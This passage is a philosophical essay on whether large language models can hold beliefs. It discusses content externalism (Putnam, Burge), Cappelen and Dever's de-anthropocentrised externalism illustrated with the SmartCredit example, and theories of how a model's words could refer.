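# Can Large Language Models Have Beliefs? De-anthropocentrised Externalism and the Extended Mind

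## Belief, content and language models: the basic ideas

A large language model is a neural network that has learned to continue text by training on an enormous amount of it. Companies usually train the network further to answer as an assistant, which produces a system like ChatGPT. If a user asks such a system where the Museum of Modern Art is, it will answer with a sentence such as "The Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street". If a friend said this, most people would assume that she believed it. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree sharply about whether the model believes it, or could believe anything at all. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, attribute much of the disagreement to researchers' prior assumptions about meaning and mind, which often go unstated.

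One approach to the question starts from meaning. *Making AI Intelligible*, by the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2021), begins with Lucie, whose bank rejects her mortgage application because a neural network has given her a credit score of 550. When she asks what the number means, the bank can tell her that it represents her creditworthiness. The bank finds it much harder to explain what makes the number mean that. This second question belongs to metasemantics, the theory of what gives a word, an output or a mental state its content. Cappelen and Dever think philosophers already have good theories of this for human language, and can apply them to AI systems after removing the features peculiar to humans. They call their position de-anthropocentrised externalism.

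A credit score could mean something without the scoring program believing anything. But on their account, an output attributes a property to a thing because its job is to produce judgements that guide action, which makes it hard to deny that the program has beliefs.

### Content and belief

The museum sentence comes from Clark and Chalmers's *The extended mind* (1998), where a woman named Inga hears about an exhibition, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Clark and Chalmers point out that she believed this even before she searched her memory. Most beliefs are like this, because a person has a vast number of them and can attend to only a few at a time. Mandelbaum and Ballarini's *Belief* (2025) defines belief in this sense as the attitude of regarding something as true. Such belief need not involve doubt, faith or long reflection.

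What Inga believes is a proposition, a complete claim that can be true or false. Other people can believe the same proposition, and a French speaker can express it in French. Ordinary reasoning seems to rely on people sharing propositions in this way. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions*, Charles believes everything Thomas said, and Thomas said that cats purr, so Charles believes that cats purr. The inference works if what Thomas said and what Charles believes are the same thing. Some philosophers doubt that propositions exist as objects in their own right. They argue that two red things have something in common without both being related to a third thing called redness. But they can still talk about what Inga believes, which is all this report needs.

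The content of a sentence or a mental state is the way it represents the world as being. A person can have a mental state with a particular content without taking that content to be true. Inga might believe that the museum is on 53rd Street, hope that it is, or merely suppose it while planning a walk. These attitudes have the same content, but the facts bear on them differently. If the museum has moved, Inga's belief is false, while her hope is unfulfilled rather than false.

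Sentences can also have content without anyone claiming that they are true. In the quiz question "True or false: the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street", the sentence after the colon has content, but nobody has asserted it. Someone who says "If the museum is on 53rd Street, we can walk" has not claimed that it is there either. The logician Gottlob Frege distinguished grasping a thought from judging it to be true, and he warned that declarative sentences tend to hide the difference, because a speaker who utters one usually does both. Philosophers use "commitment" for the further step of taking a stand on a proposition, as people do when they judge or assert it. Frege's warning matters for language models because they produce so many declarative sentences.

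### What fixes content: Twin Earth and arthritis

Externalism about content is the view that the content of a thought, such as a thought about water, depends partly on the thinker's environment, history and community. This goes against the natural assumption that content depends only on what is inside the thinker. Two thought experiments from the 1970s did the most to persuade philosophers of externalism.

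Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, imagines Twin Earth, a planet that matches Earth in almost every detail. The liquid in its lakes looks and tastes like water, and people there call it "water", but it is not H2O. It has a long chemical formula that Putnam shortens to XYZ. In 1750, before chemists on either planet could have told the two liquids apart, Oscar lives on Earth and has a counterpart on Twin Earth with the same feelings and the same interior monologue. Oscar's word "water" applies to H2O, and his counterpart's applies to XYZ. Since nothing inside the two men differs, what is inside them does not determine what their words apply to.

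Putnam argues that the word "water" did not apply to both liquids even in 1750, when nobody could tell them apart, so an Earthling who called XYZ "water" then would have been mistaken. On his account, a speaker who points at a glass and says "this is water" means whatever is the same liquid as the stuff that he and his neighbours have been calling "water", and scientists may take a very long time to find out what counts as the same liquid.

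The story has a small flaw, because human bodies are mostly water and Oscar could not have an exact duplicate on a planet without any. Putnam's more everyday example does not need a duplicate. He could not tell an elm from a beech and had exactly the same concept of both, yet his word "elm" applied to elms and not to beeches. Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, had already explained how this is possible by a division of linguistic labour. Most people who wear gold rings cannot test for gold. They rely on the few who can, and the community as a whole fixes what the word "gold" applies to.

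Putnam's conclusion was about words, and he accepted that the two Oscars shared a psychological state. Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge extended the argument to beliefs. People report beliefs with sentences, and if "water is wet" has a different content on each planet, it is hard to see how the two Oscars could believe the same thing when each sincerely says it.

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, reaches the same conclusion with an example set on Earth. A patient has many ordinary beliefs about arthritis, such as that he has had it for years and that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles. He also believes it has spread to his thigh, but gives up that belief when his doctor tells him that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same physical history and the same pains, hearing and saying the same words, but in a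 community where doctors and dictionary-makers also apply "arthritis" to various rheumatic ailments outside the joints. In that community the word does not mean arthritis, so the man has no beliefs about arthritis, and what he believes about his thigh may well be true. The contents of his beliefs differ, although everything inside his body is the same.

Internalists resist this. They hold that an exact duplicate of a thinker would share the contents of the thinker's beliefs, or at least one kind of content, called narrow content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* describes a reply to Burge by Gabriel Segal, who finds it odd to say that a man has the concept of arthritis if he thinks it can occur in the thigh. Segal would rather say that the patient has his own concept and has attached it to the wrong English word. He also points out that people reasoned with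 and acted on concepts like *witch* and *phlogiston* although neither witches nor phlogiston exist, so the environment can hardly have supplied the content of those concepts. Jerry Fodor argued that beliefs cause behaviour because of their content and that whatever causes behaviour must be inside the person, so there must be a kind of content that is inside too. Burge answered that scientists often classify causes by their normal surroundings. For example, a heart and a similar organ that pumps waste would be different organs, even if a surgeon could swap one for the other.

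Segal's reply seems to work better against the arthritis case than against the elm case. One can always redescribe the patient as having an idiosyncratic concept. But if Putnam points at a beech and calls it an elm, he has said something false, and nothing in his head explains why, because his concepts of the two trees were the same. Still, the dispute remains open. Gertler (2012), in *Understanding the Internalism-Externalism Debate*, found no consensus and cited a 2009 survey in which only a bare majority of philosophers called themselves externalists.

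Beliefs can still be inside the head if externalism about content is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* borrows Donald Davidson's comparison with sunburn, which must be caused by the sun but is still on the skin. Clark and Chalmers's extended mind thesis is a different kind of externalism, on which a notebook can be part of a person's mind. It concerns where mental states are rather than what fixes their content, and a philosopher can accept either view while rejecting the other.

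Externalism about content also doesn't show that anything has beliefs. Oscar and the patient are people, and both stories take for granted that they have beliefs, so the only issue is what they believe. Fodor at one time treated the two questions separately, explaining what makes a state a belief by its role inside the individual and what gives it its content by its relation to the outside world. Someone could therefore agree with Putnam and Burge, grant that a model's word "water" refers to water, and still deny that the model believes anything about water.

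### How a language model is made and run

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary that might come next:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network receives stretches of text and computes probabilities for the next token. An algorithm compares these with the token that came next and adjusts the numerical weights on the network's internal connections to make the error slightly smaller. This process repeats over text that often runs to trillions of words. Given the string "The Museum of Modern Art is on", a network with random weights will spread its probability roughly evenly over the whole vocabulary. After training, it will favour tokens like "53" or "West", because people have written down the museum's address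 many times. Whatever the network has retained about the museum is in its weights, mixed in with everything else, rather than in a table that a programmer filled in.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each token's internal representation draws on information from surrounding tokens. In Millière and Buckner's example, "The student chose the class because it was easy", the network has to connect "it" with "class" rather than "student".

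Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. It might follow "Where is the Museum of Modern Art?" with more questions that tourists ask. Developers therefore train it further on example conversations, and then on feedback. People rank alternative responses, and training adjusts the weights to favour responses like the ones they preferred, usually the more helpful, honest and harmless ones. Some feedback instead comes from another model that grades responses, or from a program that checks whether code runs or a sum is correct.

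Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that because a network learned to predict the next token, it does nothing but predict tokens, and so cannot reason or believe. The argument ignores later training, which optimises the network for other things, and it treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. I think many readers will agree with them, but their point only removes a bad argument against belief in models, without giving an argument in favour.

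After training, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model. The network itself produces only probabilities. Separate software picks a token, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back in, repeating this until the answer is complete. The software can always pick the most likely token, but it often samples, drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. If "53" has a probability of 0.95 and "54" has 0.02, the same question will occasionally produce the wrong street.

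A network's context window is the text it can take into account at one time. In a chat, this normally includes the conversation so far. Without tools or memory, a model has nothing from earlier conversations to go on except what training left in its weights. With tools, a model can output a request for a web search or a calculation, and the surrounding software carries it out and inserts the result into the context. With memory, the software saves notes from one conversation and inserts them into later ones. So when an assistant produces the museum's address, the address may have come from the weights, from a web page retrieved a second earlier, or from a note saved last month.

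### One sentence in three places

The museum sentence can appear in a notebook, in a person's beliefs and in a model's output. The notebook belongs to Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease in Clark and Chalmers's paper, who writes down what he needs to remember. His sentence has a content only because people read and write English; the ink marks by themselves could have meant anything. Nobody supposes that the notebook believes the sentence, but Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto does, even while the notebook is shut. Inga's case includes a content, an attitude towards it, and a person who holds that attitude.

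It is less clear which of these are present in the model, and it helps to consider them separately. The first question is whether the output refers. The name in it may pick out the museum in Manhattan, or may only seem to, as a cloud can look like a face. A sceptic will emphasise that the network learned from text alone and has never had contact with a museum. An externalist can reply that Putnam could refer to elms without being able to recognise one.

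Does the output attribute being on 53rd Street to the museum? Such attribution, called predication, takes more than naming a thing and naming a property. Someone who reads "the Museum of Modern Art" and "being on 53rd Street" aloud from two index cards has mentioned a museum and a location but made no claim about either.

Belief requires taking a proposition to be true. A model can produce the museum sentence in answer to a question, as an item in a quiz, or as a line in a short story. The sentence may well refer and predicate in all three cases, as a novelist's sentences do, so its wording alone cannot show that there is a belief behind it.

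If something does take it to be true that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street, that thing could be the network with its fixed weights, which may be serving thousands of conversations at once, or just one of those conversations. It could also be the assistant character that later training produced, the whole system including its search tool and saved notes, or perhaps the user who has come to rely on it. The choice matters because the same weights can produce conflicting sentences. A model that has just given the right address may, when asked to write dialogue for a lost tourist, produce "The Museum of Modern Art is on 42nd Street". Anyone who says the weights hold the belief about 53rd Street has to explain why the tourist's line does not count against that claim.

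## Cappelen and Dever's method: theories of meaning without the human bias

Cappelen and Dever start with a machine's output and what gives it content, and put aside the question of what might hold a belief. They published *Making AI Intelligible* in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, and wrote it mainly about classifiers, which take in data about a case and assign it a label, such as "malignant" or "benign" for a tumour. Classifiers do not hold conversations, so Cappelen and Dever's method needs some adjustment to apply to a language model.

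Their main example is SmartCredit, the fictional neural network that gave Lucie her score of 550 and classified her as high risk. The book offers, as models, several altered theories of how this classification gets its content, rather than defending a single one.

Chapter 4 gives three reasons for this method. Cappelen and Dever hold that philosophers should explain AI content by looking at environment and society rather than computation, but that existing theories of this kind are too closely tied to human beings. Since there are many ways to loosen that tie, they think philosophers need a higher-level principle for choosing among them.

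### Looking outside the program

Suppose a program tests whether a number is prime. A programmer who read the code would see it dividing the number by smaller ones and checking for remainders, and she could work out that the output has to do with primes. If she inspected SmartCredit, she would find only weights and multiplications, none of which concern loans. The same arithmetic could in principle be used to grade wheat. Cappelen and Dever conclude that SmartCredit's verdict is about credit because of facts outside the program, namely how people built it and what they do with it.

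Cappelen and Dever compare content with the value of money. A chemist could analyse a banknote's paper and ink for years without learning why it has value, because its value depends on people accepting it in exchange within an economy and a legal system.

The two programs differ less than they seem to, but this helps Cappelen and Dever's case. Even the prime tester only manipulates patterns of voltage, which stand for numbers because people read them that way.

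It is harder to say whether the program's internal workings contribute anything to the content. Suppose the bank mistakenly installs a copy of SmartCredit with random weights. The screen still shows "high risk" beside some names, and the staff still turn those people down. The broken program's output still seems to mean that those people are high risk, just as a stopped clock still shows three o'clock. Here the surroundings alone appear to supply the content. But nobody thinks the clock believes it is three o'clock, so content that requires so little of a machine does not bring it much closer to having beliefs.

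### Theories built for people

Philosophers have several explanations of why a hiker's shout of "Snake!" is about snakes. Followers of Saul Kripke would say that she learned the word through a chain of speakers going back to people who were looking at snakes. Those who tie content to evolution would point to ancestors who survived because something in them responded to snakes. Paul Grice explained meaning by what speakers intend their hearers to understand. Donald Davidson looked for the interpretation that makes the best sense of what a speaker perceives and does.

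SmartCredit has no ancestors, has never seen Lucie, and probably intends nothing. If any of these theories is right about what all content requires, SmartCredit's verdict on Lucie means nothing. Cappelen and Dever conclude instead that philosophers have mistaken features of human beings for features of meaning.

Cappelen and Dever call their remedy anthropocentric abstraction. The philosopher takes an existing theory, finds the parts that only humans satisfy, and replaces each with something more general that people and machines can both satisfy. *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (Cappelen and Dever 2024) gives brief examples. In Davidson's theory, data input might replace perception and data output might replace action. In Grice's, the programmers' intentions might replace the speaker's intentions in conversation. The human and machine theories then become two instances of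 a wider theory.

To do this, the philosopher needs to know where people and AI systems differ. The systems Cappelen and Dever discuss have no appetites or fears and no direct control over a body. They may be unable to take part in the conventions that hold a community of speakers together. Cappelen and Dever also thought it plausible that these systems had no beliefs or desires. But people made the systems deliberately, for tasks that people care about, and a theory of machine content can use that fact. Mścisławski (2022), in *Is AI case that is explainable, intelligible or hopeless?*, a review of the book, objects that this contrast assumes nobody made human beings deliberately. A theist would deny that assumption, but the objection matters little, because designers can give SmartCredit a purpose whether or not people have a designer too.

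Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, doubts that philosophers needed AI to discover the bias. Davidson had already imagined Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a human being that comes into existence by a fluke. Swampman has no evolutionary history, yet it is hard to believe that he has no thoughts, so a theory that ties content to evolution must be too narrow. Eklund thinks Swampman is a better example of this than SmartCredit. Swampman resembles people so closely that he seems to be a real thinker, whereas people may say that a machine's outputs have content only because it is convenient.

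Swampman is a cleaner counterexample to evolutionary theories of meaning than AI systems are, but he is no counterexample to theories that require perception or intention, because he can see, act and intend from his first moment. AI systems would be counterexamples to those theories if they have contents at all. Someone who doubts that they do can keep the old theories and say that SmartCredit doesn't meet their conditions.

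### Alex, Bea and Ceres

Dropping human features from a theory of meaning can produce nonsense if too many are dropped. In the 2024 paper, Cappelen and Dever imagine a man who claims that his pet rock is saying that it is snowing. A friend points out that the rock has no beliefs or intentions and has never joined a community of speakers. The man answers that these requirements apply only to humans, and that rocks get their content from the position of their quartz crystals.

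The guiding principle in the 2021 book comes from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who proposed it for interpreting people. Under an older rule, the principle of charity, interpreters should prefer readings that make most of a speaker's beliefs true. Suppose Alex is looking at Bea and forms beliefs about her by some hopeless method, such as reading her character from her face. The beliefs are all false of Bea but happen to be true of Ceres, whom Alex has never met or heard of. Under the principle of charity, we should interpret Alex's beliefs as being about Ceres, which is absurd.

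Williamson's rule is to maximise knowledge instead of truth. If Alex's beliefs were about Ceres, they would be true only by luck, so they would not be knowledge. Because he can see Bea, he is in a position to know things about her, so his beliefs are about her, even though they are false.

The rule can also explain why a particular mechanism fixes content. Cappelen and Dever ask why the name "Aristotle" refers to the man at the start of the chain of uses, rather than to whoever best fits the descriptions speakers have in mind. One answer is that people use names to pass on and accumulate knowledge about distant individuals. Speakers are often partly mistaken about those individuals, so a chain of uses serves that purpose better than descriptions would. Cappelen and Dever call this kind of explanation "meta-metasemantics", because it concerns why a particular theory of what fixes content is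 correct.

Williamson's version depends on what the speaker or thinker knows. SmartCredit may not know anything, so Cappelen and Dever use the interpreter's knowledge instead. On their version, the right theory of SmartCredit's content is the one on which the people who use its verdicts gain the most knowledge from them. In the 2024 paper they also mention the possibility of treating human knowledge as one form of a more general state of tracking evidence, and crediting AI systems with a different form of it.

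Their rule seems to give a sensible result for Lucie. "High risk" could mean that a person is likely to default on a loan, or that their data pushes SmartCredit's arithmetic past a certain threshold. If it meant the second, the verdict would never be false, because SmartCredit gives it to exactly those people. But a loan officer who understood it that way would learn only about the program's arithmetic, not whether Lucie is likely to repay.

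But knowledge about the threshold is still knowledge. If "high risk" is about the threshold, the loan officer learns something from every verdict, whereas if it is about defaulting, she learns something only when SmartCredit is right and reliable enough. So the threshold reading does better if we simply count the things she learns. The default reading does better only if knowledge about repayment counts for more, and the obvious reason to count it for more is that the bank wants it. Mścisławski picks out a related question from the book, whether the rule should maximise general or specific knowledge.

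### Does content depend on what people want to know?

Suppose a debt charity also receives SmartCredit's verdicts and uses them to find people who need help. The charity learns most if "high risk" means a person is struggling with money, and the bank learns most if it means she is likely to default. Lucie may be struggling and still be certain to repay, because her sister has promised to cover any missed payment. If content depends on the interpreter's interests, the verdict that she is high risk would then be true for the charity and false for the bank.

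The book accepts much of this. In Mścisławski's account of its chapter on names, what an AI system's results are about depends on the interpreter's aims. This need not let any single reader decide what a verdict means. Content could depend on the purposes of the community that built and uses the system, just as a banknote's value depends on what people will do for it and not on what its owner wishes.

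That reply works only if something settles which community counts, and the rule of maximising the interpreter's knowledge does not settle it. The designers, the bank and the charity may all want different things from SmartCredit. Lucie is an interpreter too, and she probably most wants to know why the bank turned her down.

It would be much stranger for the content of beliefs to vary in this way. What Inga believes about the museum does not change with what a listener hopes to learn from her. If a language model has beliefs, we would expect their contents to be equally independent of its users, and then Williamson's original rule would apply. The interpreter's version suits systems that know nothing. Cappelen and Dever argue in *Going Whole Hog* (2025) that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent, and if they are right, their earlier reason for turning to the interpreter does not apply to it.

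### How tightly the principle constrains the theory

Cappelen and Dever answer the owner of the pet rock by comparing content to a recession. A recession is a slowdown in economic growth. In a barter economy without money, banks or jobs, it could consist of a decline in barter, but not of rising unemployment or of everyone needing a haircut. We can test a proposed explanation of content the same way, by asking what content is and whether the proposed facts could produce it. If content is a matter of truth conditions, meaning what the world has to be like for something to be true, then an explanation has to show why one state has different truth conditions from another. The arrangement of crystals in a rock cannot explain such a difference.

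This test depends on what content is, and Mścisławski complains that Cappelen and Dever never explain this in their 2021 book. He also finds their changes of theory abrupt. They adapt Kripke's theory to the label "high risk", then use a theory of mental files for names and a function-based theory for predication, without making clear whether the earlier tools have failed for good. Since they are offering models, they are entitled to try several, but a reader who accepts the general method still does not know which altered theory to apply to a new system.

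The test excludes rocks, but it allows conflicting theories. One theorist might replace the speaker's intentions in Grice's account with those of SmartCredit's programmers, while another might use those of the bank that bought it. Either could explain why "high risk" has the truth conditions it has, but the two would disagree whenever the programmers and the bank had different things in mind. The choice between them then depends on the interpreter's knowledge, and therefore on whose knowledge counts.

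Eklund's main objection concerns the levels. If a higher-level principle determines which theory of content is correct, one can ask what determines that the principle is correct, and so on without end. Cappelen and Dever accept this endless hierarchy, but Eklund points out that each fact about meaning would then hold because of a further one, and many philosophers think such endless chains of dependence are impossible. He suggests that the rule of maximising knowledge may instead be a general theory of how expressions get their meanings. It would include theories about names and other particular kinds of expression as special cases, but it would not make them correct.

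Eklund's arrangement is simpler, and it keeps what anthropocentric abstraction needs, a general rule that philosophers can use to decide which features to preserve. However, it makes the change from Alex's knowledge to the bank's knowledge harder to justify. A general theory of meaning has to cover both Alex and SmartCredit, so it must explain what determines when to use the speaker's knowledge, as with Alex, and when to use the interpreter's, as with SmartCredit.

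### Doing without content

The second chapter of the book is a dialogue with Alfred, a fictional AI specialist who thinks that SmartCredit is good software built on sound mathematics and that philosophers should leave it alone. Cappelen and Dever answer that such systems increasingly help to decide who gets a loan, what diagnosis a patient receives, and whom the police suspect of a crime, and that the people affected deserve more than an assurance that the software is good.

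The last chapter discusses a more careful opposing view, called "No-Content-Just-Evidence". On this view, the verdict on Lucie has no content but is evidence about her, as the rings in a tree stump are evidence of the tree's age. The rings do not mean anything in the way a sentence does, but someone who knows how they form can learn from them.

Cappelen and Dever reply with adversarial images. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image classifier that had labelled it correctly will confidently label it as something else. A classifier can therefore match human judgement over a long run of pictures while responding to something quite different in them. Anyone who treats the labels purely as evidence relies on this past match, but if the match was a coincidence, it is a poor reason to trust the classifier on new pictures. Cappelen and Dever therefore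 think that people still need to know what the classifier's outputs are about.

The reply shows that correlation is not enough, but it does not clearly show that content is needed. A barometer used to predict the weather will mislead its owner if she carries it up a mountain. To avoid this, she has to learn how air pressure moves the needle, but she does not have to suppose that the needle's position is a claim about the weather. A defender of the evidence view can say that people who use image classifiers should likewise find out which features of a picture cause the label, but do not have to suppose that the label is a claim about the picture.

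The book makes a better argument in its discussion of explainable AI, the field that tries to make automated decisions understandable. As Mścisławski reports it, the argument is that reasons have content, so a system without content cannot supply any. Unlike a tree ring, a reason is something Lucie can dispute, for instance by showing that she never missed the payment the bank says she missed. But the bank's staff could give reasons of their own and cite the score as evidence, much as a doctor cites an X-ray. So the evidence view remains a serious option for a system like SmartCredit.

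It fits language models less well. Many of the sentences a model produces are new, so nobody has a record of what usually accompanies them. Users learn from them by understanding them as English. A defender could still say that English supplies the meaning and the model supplies only evidence that the sentence is true. On that view, the museum sentence on the screen has content, but that content comes from English, and the model need not have taken any position on it.

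### Contents that people may not share

Cappelen and Dever's 2021 book builds on the premise that AI outputs seem to have the same contents as the corresponding human sentences, as Nikhil Mahant describes it in a review for *Philosophical Quarterly*. In their 2024 paper, they take seriously the possibility that some outputs do not. They imagine a community where people are dying younger and nobody can find out why. Researchers give a data-mining system everything from hospital records and weather patterns to traffic data, and it identifies a crucial factor. It points to some patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure as examples. The factor might be a known disease, or it might fit none of the categories people have, so that they could not describe it even with the examples in front of them.

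In that case people at least know that the system has sorted things into a category. They would be worse off with a map-making system that was free to redesign its own methods and gradually merged space, time and politics in ways that no human could read. Cappelen and Dever suggest that even the familiar English sentences produced by GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, might have contents with no truth conditions. Those contents might instead be something like constraints on probabilities. They also suggest that the source of GPT-3's contents could be foreign to us. Much of its training text came from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and how the archive selects and stores text might help to determine what the model means by "snow is white".

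Eklund sorts these cases more finely, reserving "alien" for languages whose sentences are not made of anything like names and predicates, or which have no sentences with truth conditions. Strange categories alone do not make a language alien. For example, the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are either green and observed before a certain future date, or blue and not observed before then, but it works as an ordinary predicate. Eklund thinks alien languages are possible, chiefly because he has found no good argument against them. He is much less sure that AI systems use them. A model that learns by general methods, without whatever innate equipment for language humans may have, might produce sentences that look like English but have a different underlying structure. Eklund calls this speculation, and allows that the most reasonable view may be that the model's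 sentences mean what ours do.

There is a good case for that view of present-day assistants. Visitors who read an assistant's sentence "The Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street" as English can use it to find the museum, and the same is true of a vast number of other sentences. It would be remarkable if these sentences expressed something else and still guided people so well. The rule of maximising the interpreter's knowledge also favours reading them as English, because users learn the most from them that way. But this argument is about the outputs, and it leaves open whether the states inside the network have the same contents.

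Where the contents do differ, Cappelen and Dever see two ways for people to cope. One is to find a human content that corresponds to the alien one without being the same. "Ouch" expresses pain and "I am in pain" reports it, so they differ in meaning, but a listener who took one for the other would manage well enough. The other way is to acquire the alien content by introducing a word, "gloobish", for whatever the data-mining system has found. If people define it as "whatever makes the system's red light flash", they gain almost nothing. They would do better if the system fixed what the word applies to, as experts on trees did for Putnam's "elm", so that "gloobish" stood for the property itself. Cappelen and Dever are unsure whether this would work, because deferring to someone may involve thinking that they know more about the subject, and an AI system may not be capable of knowledge.

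Contents without truth conditions would matter most for the question of belief. If a state's content could be neither true nor false, the machine would have nothing to take as true, so the state would not be a belief, though it might still guide what the machine does and people might learn to use it.

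## How a machine's words could refer

Cappelen and Dever have to explain three things about SmartCredit's verdict that Lucie is high risk: what makes "high risk" stand for a property of borrowers, what makes the verdict about Lucie and not another customer, and what makes it attribute that property to her. They think content can arise in more than one way, so they use a different theory for each task, although philosophers usually treat these theories as rivals.

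### "High risk"

The paper starts from Kripke, who explained names by the history of their use. In one of his examples, Richard Feynman's parents name him and talk about him to their friends, the friends talk to other people, and eventually a man in a marketplace hears the name. The man may know only that Feynman is a famous physicist, and he might not be able to tell him from Murray Gell-Mann, another famous physicist. He still refers to Feynman when he uses the name, because a chain of speakers connects his use of it to the original naming.

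Such a chain must begin with someone fixing what the name refers to, by pointing at the thing or describing it. Kripke thought that each person who then picks up the name must intend to use it for whatever the previous speaker used it for. If someone hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to his pet aardvark, he has started a new chain.

SmartCredit has never pointed at a risky borrower and has no intentions, so Cappelen and Dever look to its training to explain how its outputs could refer. The programmers collect old loan cases and label each one "high risk" or "low risk". The network classifies the cases, a formula scores its answers against the labels, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the score. Cappelen and Dever propose that, after enough rounds, the output "high risk" stands for the property the programmers were labelling.

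The proposal needs more detail before it gives definite answers. Suppose a programmer, Pat, mislabels as high risk three people who repaid their loans. The cases with that label now share only the odd property of being high risk or being one of those three people. If we say, as seems natural, that the label still refers to high risk because that is what Pat meant to mark, we bring an intention back into the theory, though it is Pat's and not the machine's.

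The choice of scoring formula also causes trouble, because log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score, and both are common. Suppose a borrower defaulted, and the network had given her a probability of only 0.01 of being high risk. The Brier score squares the error, which gives (1 − 0.01)² ≈ 0.980, while log loss gives −log₁₀(0.01) = 2. If the network had given her 0.001 instead, the Brier score would rise only to 0.998, but log loss would rise to 3.

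Cappelen and Dever imagine that SmartCredit often makes confident mistakes about bitcoin speculators. A theorist might hold that its output stands for the simplest property that would earn it a good score. That property might be "high risk" under the Brier score, but "bitcoin speculator or high risk" under log loss. Cappelen and Dever would choose whichever interpretation gives users more knowledge, so the answer could depend on how many speculators apply for loans. It seems simpler to hold that the labels fix the property whichever score is used, and that SmartCredit is bad at judging speculators.

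In a trained system, copying and modifying the program takes the place of passing on a name. If engineers in Oslo train a network on photographs of ducks and email it to Austin, the copy's outputs are presumably about ducks too. A harder case is a cancer detector that keeps adjusting its own categories after training. It might become better at finding cancer than the doctors who labelled its first cases, settle on a medically sounder category than cancer, or start sorting patients by a medically irrelevant feature of their blood. Cappelen and Dever doubt that every question about what such a system's outputs refer to already has an answer. They expect people to decide many of these questions as they get used to living with these systems.

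### "Lucie"

The name "Lucie" plays little part in SmartCredit's calculations. The program receives a lot of financial and personal data and works out whether someone with all those characteristics is high risk. One could therefore read its verdict as "whoever fits this data is high risk", with the bank adding that this person is Lucie. But with so much data, some of it is bound to be wrong. If the file includes another customer's missed payment, Lucie does not fit the data, and perhaps nobody does.

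Cappelen and Dever avoid this with the theory of mental files. On this theory, people keep what they have learned about each individual together, as if in a file. What the file is about depends on where the information came from, so a file can be about Lucie even if everything in it is false of her. The philosopher Gareth Evans held that a name refers to the dominant source of the information that speakers associate with it. He imagined a youth nicknamed Turnip who leaves his village. Many years later a stranger settles there, and the old villagers mistake him for Turnip and call him by that name. At first the name still refers to the man who left. But as the villagers see more of the newcomer, he becomes the source of most of what they associate with the name, and eventually "Turnip" refers to him.

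If SmartCredit's data about an applicant works like a file, the verdict is about Lucie because she is the file's dominant source, and one stray payment doesn't change that. Reference can also shift in machines. In one of the book's cases, a system that forecasts economic health learns from data about the whole United States, then gradually comes to rely on the data from California. When it reports that the economy is doing well, the report could be about the American economy or the Californian one. Its forecasts are more accurate for California but still fairly good for the whole country, so which economy it refers to depends on whether its users care more about precise or general knowledge.

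Cappelen and Dever's official statement of the principle mentions only information that a system receives in training. This must be a slip, or at least too narrow, because Lucie sent in her details long after the programmers had finished training SmartCredit. The principle also has to cover data that a system receives in use.

### Joining a chain of uses

Unlike SmartCredit, a language model learns its words from existing text, without anyone labelling examples for it. The people who wrote that text were already using "elm" to refer to elms, so the model may not need an anchoring event of its own.

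Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, develop this idea with two cases. In one, ants at a picnic happen to leave a trail that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the other, Luke texts the same sentence after reading it in a short article, and it is all he has ever heard about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. The sentence is false, because Kurt Gödel proved the result. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, even though his only belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. Luke's words refer to Peano because his use of the name goes back, through other people's uses, to Peano.

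A model that learned from the same article and produced the same sentence would have a similar history behind its word "Peano". Sceptics often object that a model has only received strings of symbols, and that nobody could learn what symbols refer to from their shapes alone. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrate this with an imaginary octopus that eavesdrops on people and learns to imitate their talk of coconuts without ever having been on land. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that people have used the strings in training text to refer to things, and that this history can fix what a word refers to without the user knowing anything about it.

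They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with a text screen that responds to his brainwaves, and who gradually learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would agree that Izzy can refer to Peano, which shows that someone isolated from the world can still refer. The example is weaker evidence that a model can refer, because Izzy is a human being who wants to get out, and we may accept him as one of us partly because he has a mind.

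Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), argues that a word's history is not enough to fix what it refers to. History explains why "water" refers to H2O and not to XYZ, because XYZ was never present when people on Earth used the word. But it does not explain why "water" refers to H2O and not to oxygen, because oxygen was present whenever H2O was. Deferring to chemists does not obviously help, since they also use "water" for impure samples and vary the standard of purity to suit the experiment.

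This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks history alone first gave "water" its reference. It matters less for language models, because people's word already referred to H2O rather than oxygen before any model learned from their writing. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether a model can inherit that reference. Ostertag's more direct objection is that Kripke required each new speaker to intend to keep the reference.

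### Does passing on a name take an intention?

Mandelkern and Linzen agree that reference may require some intention, but they think it would have to be very slight. Luke doesn't have to think about his speech community, and small children use names without knowing what a community is. At most, a speaker needs an implicit intention to use the word as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether language models have even that.

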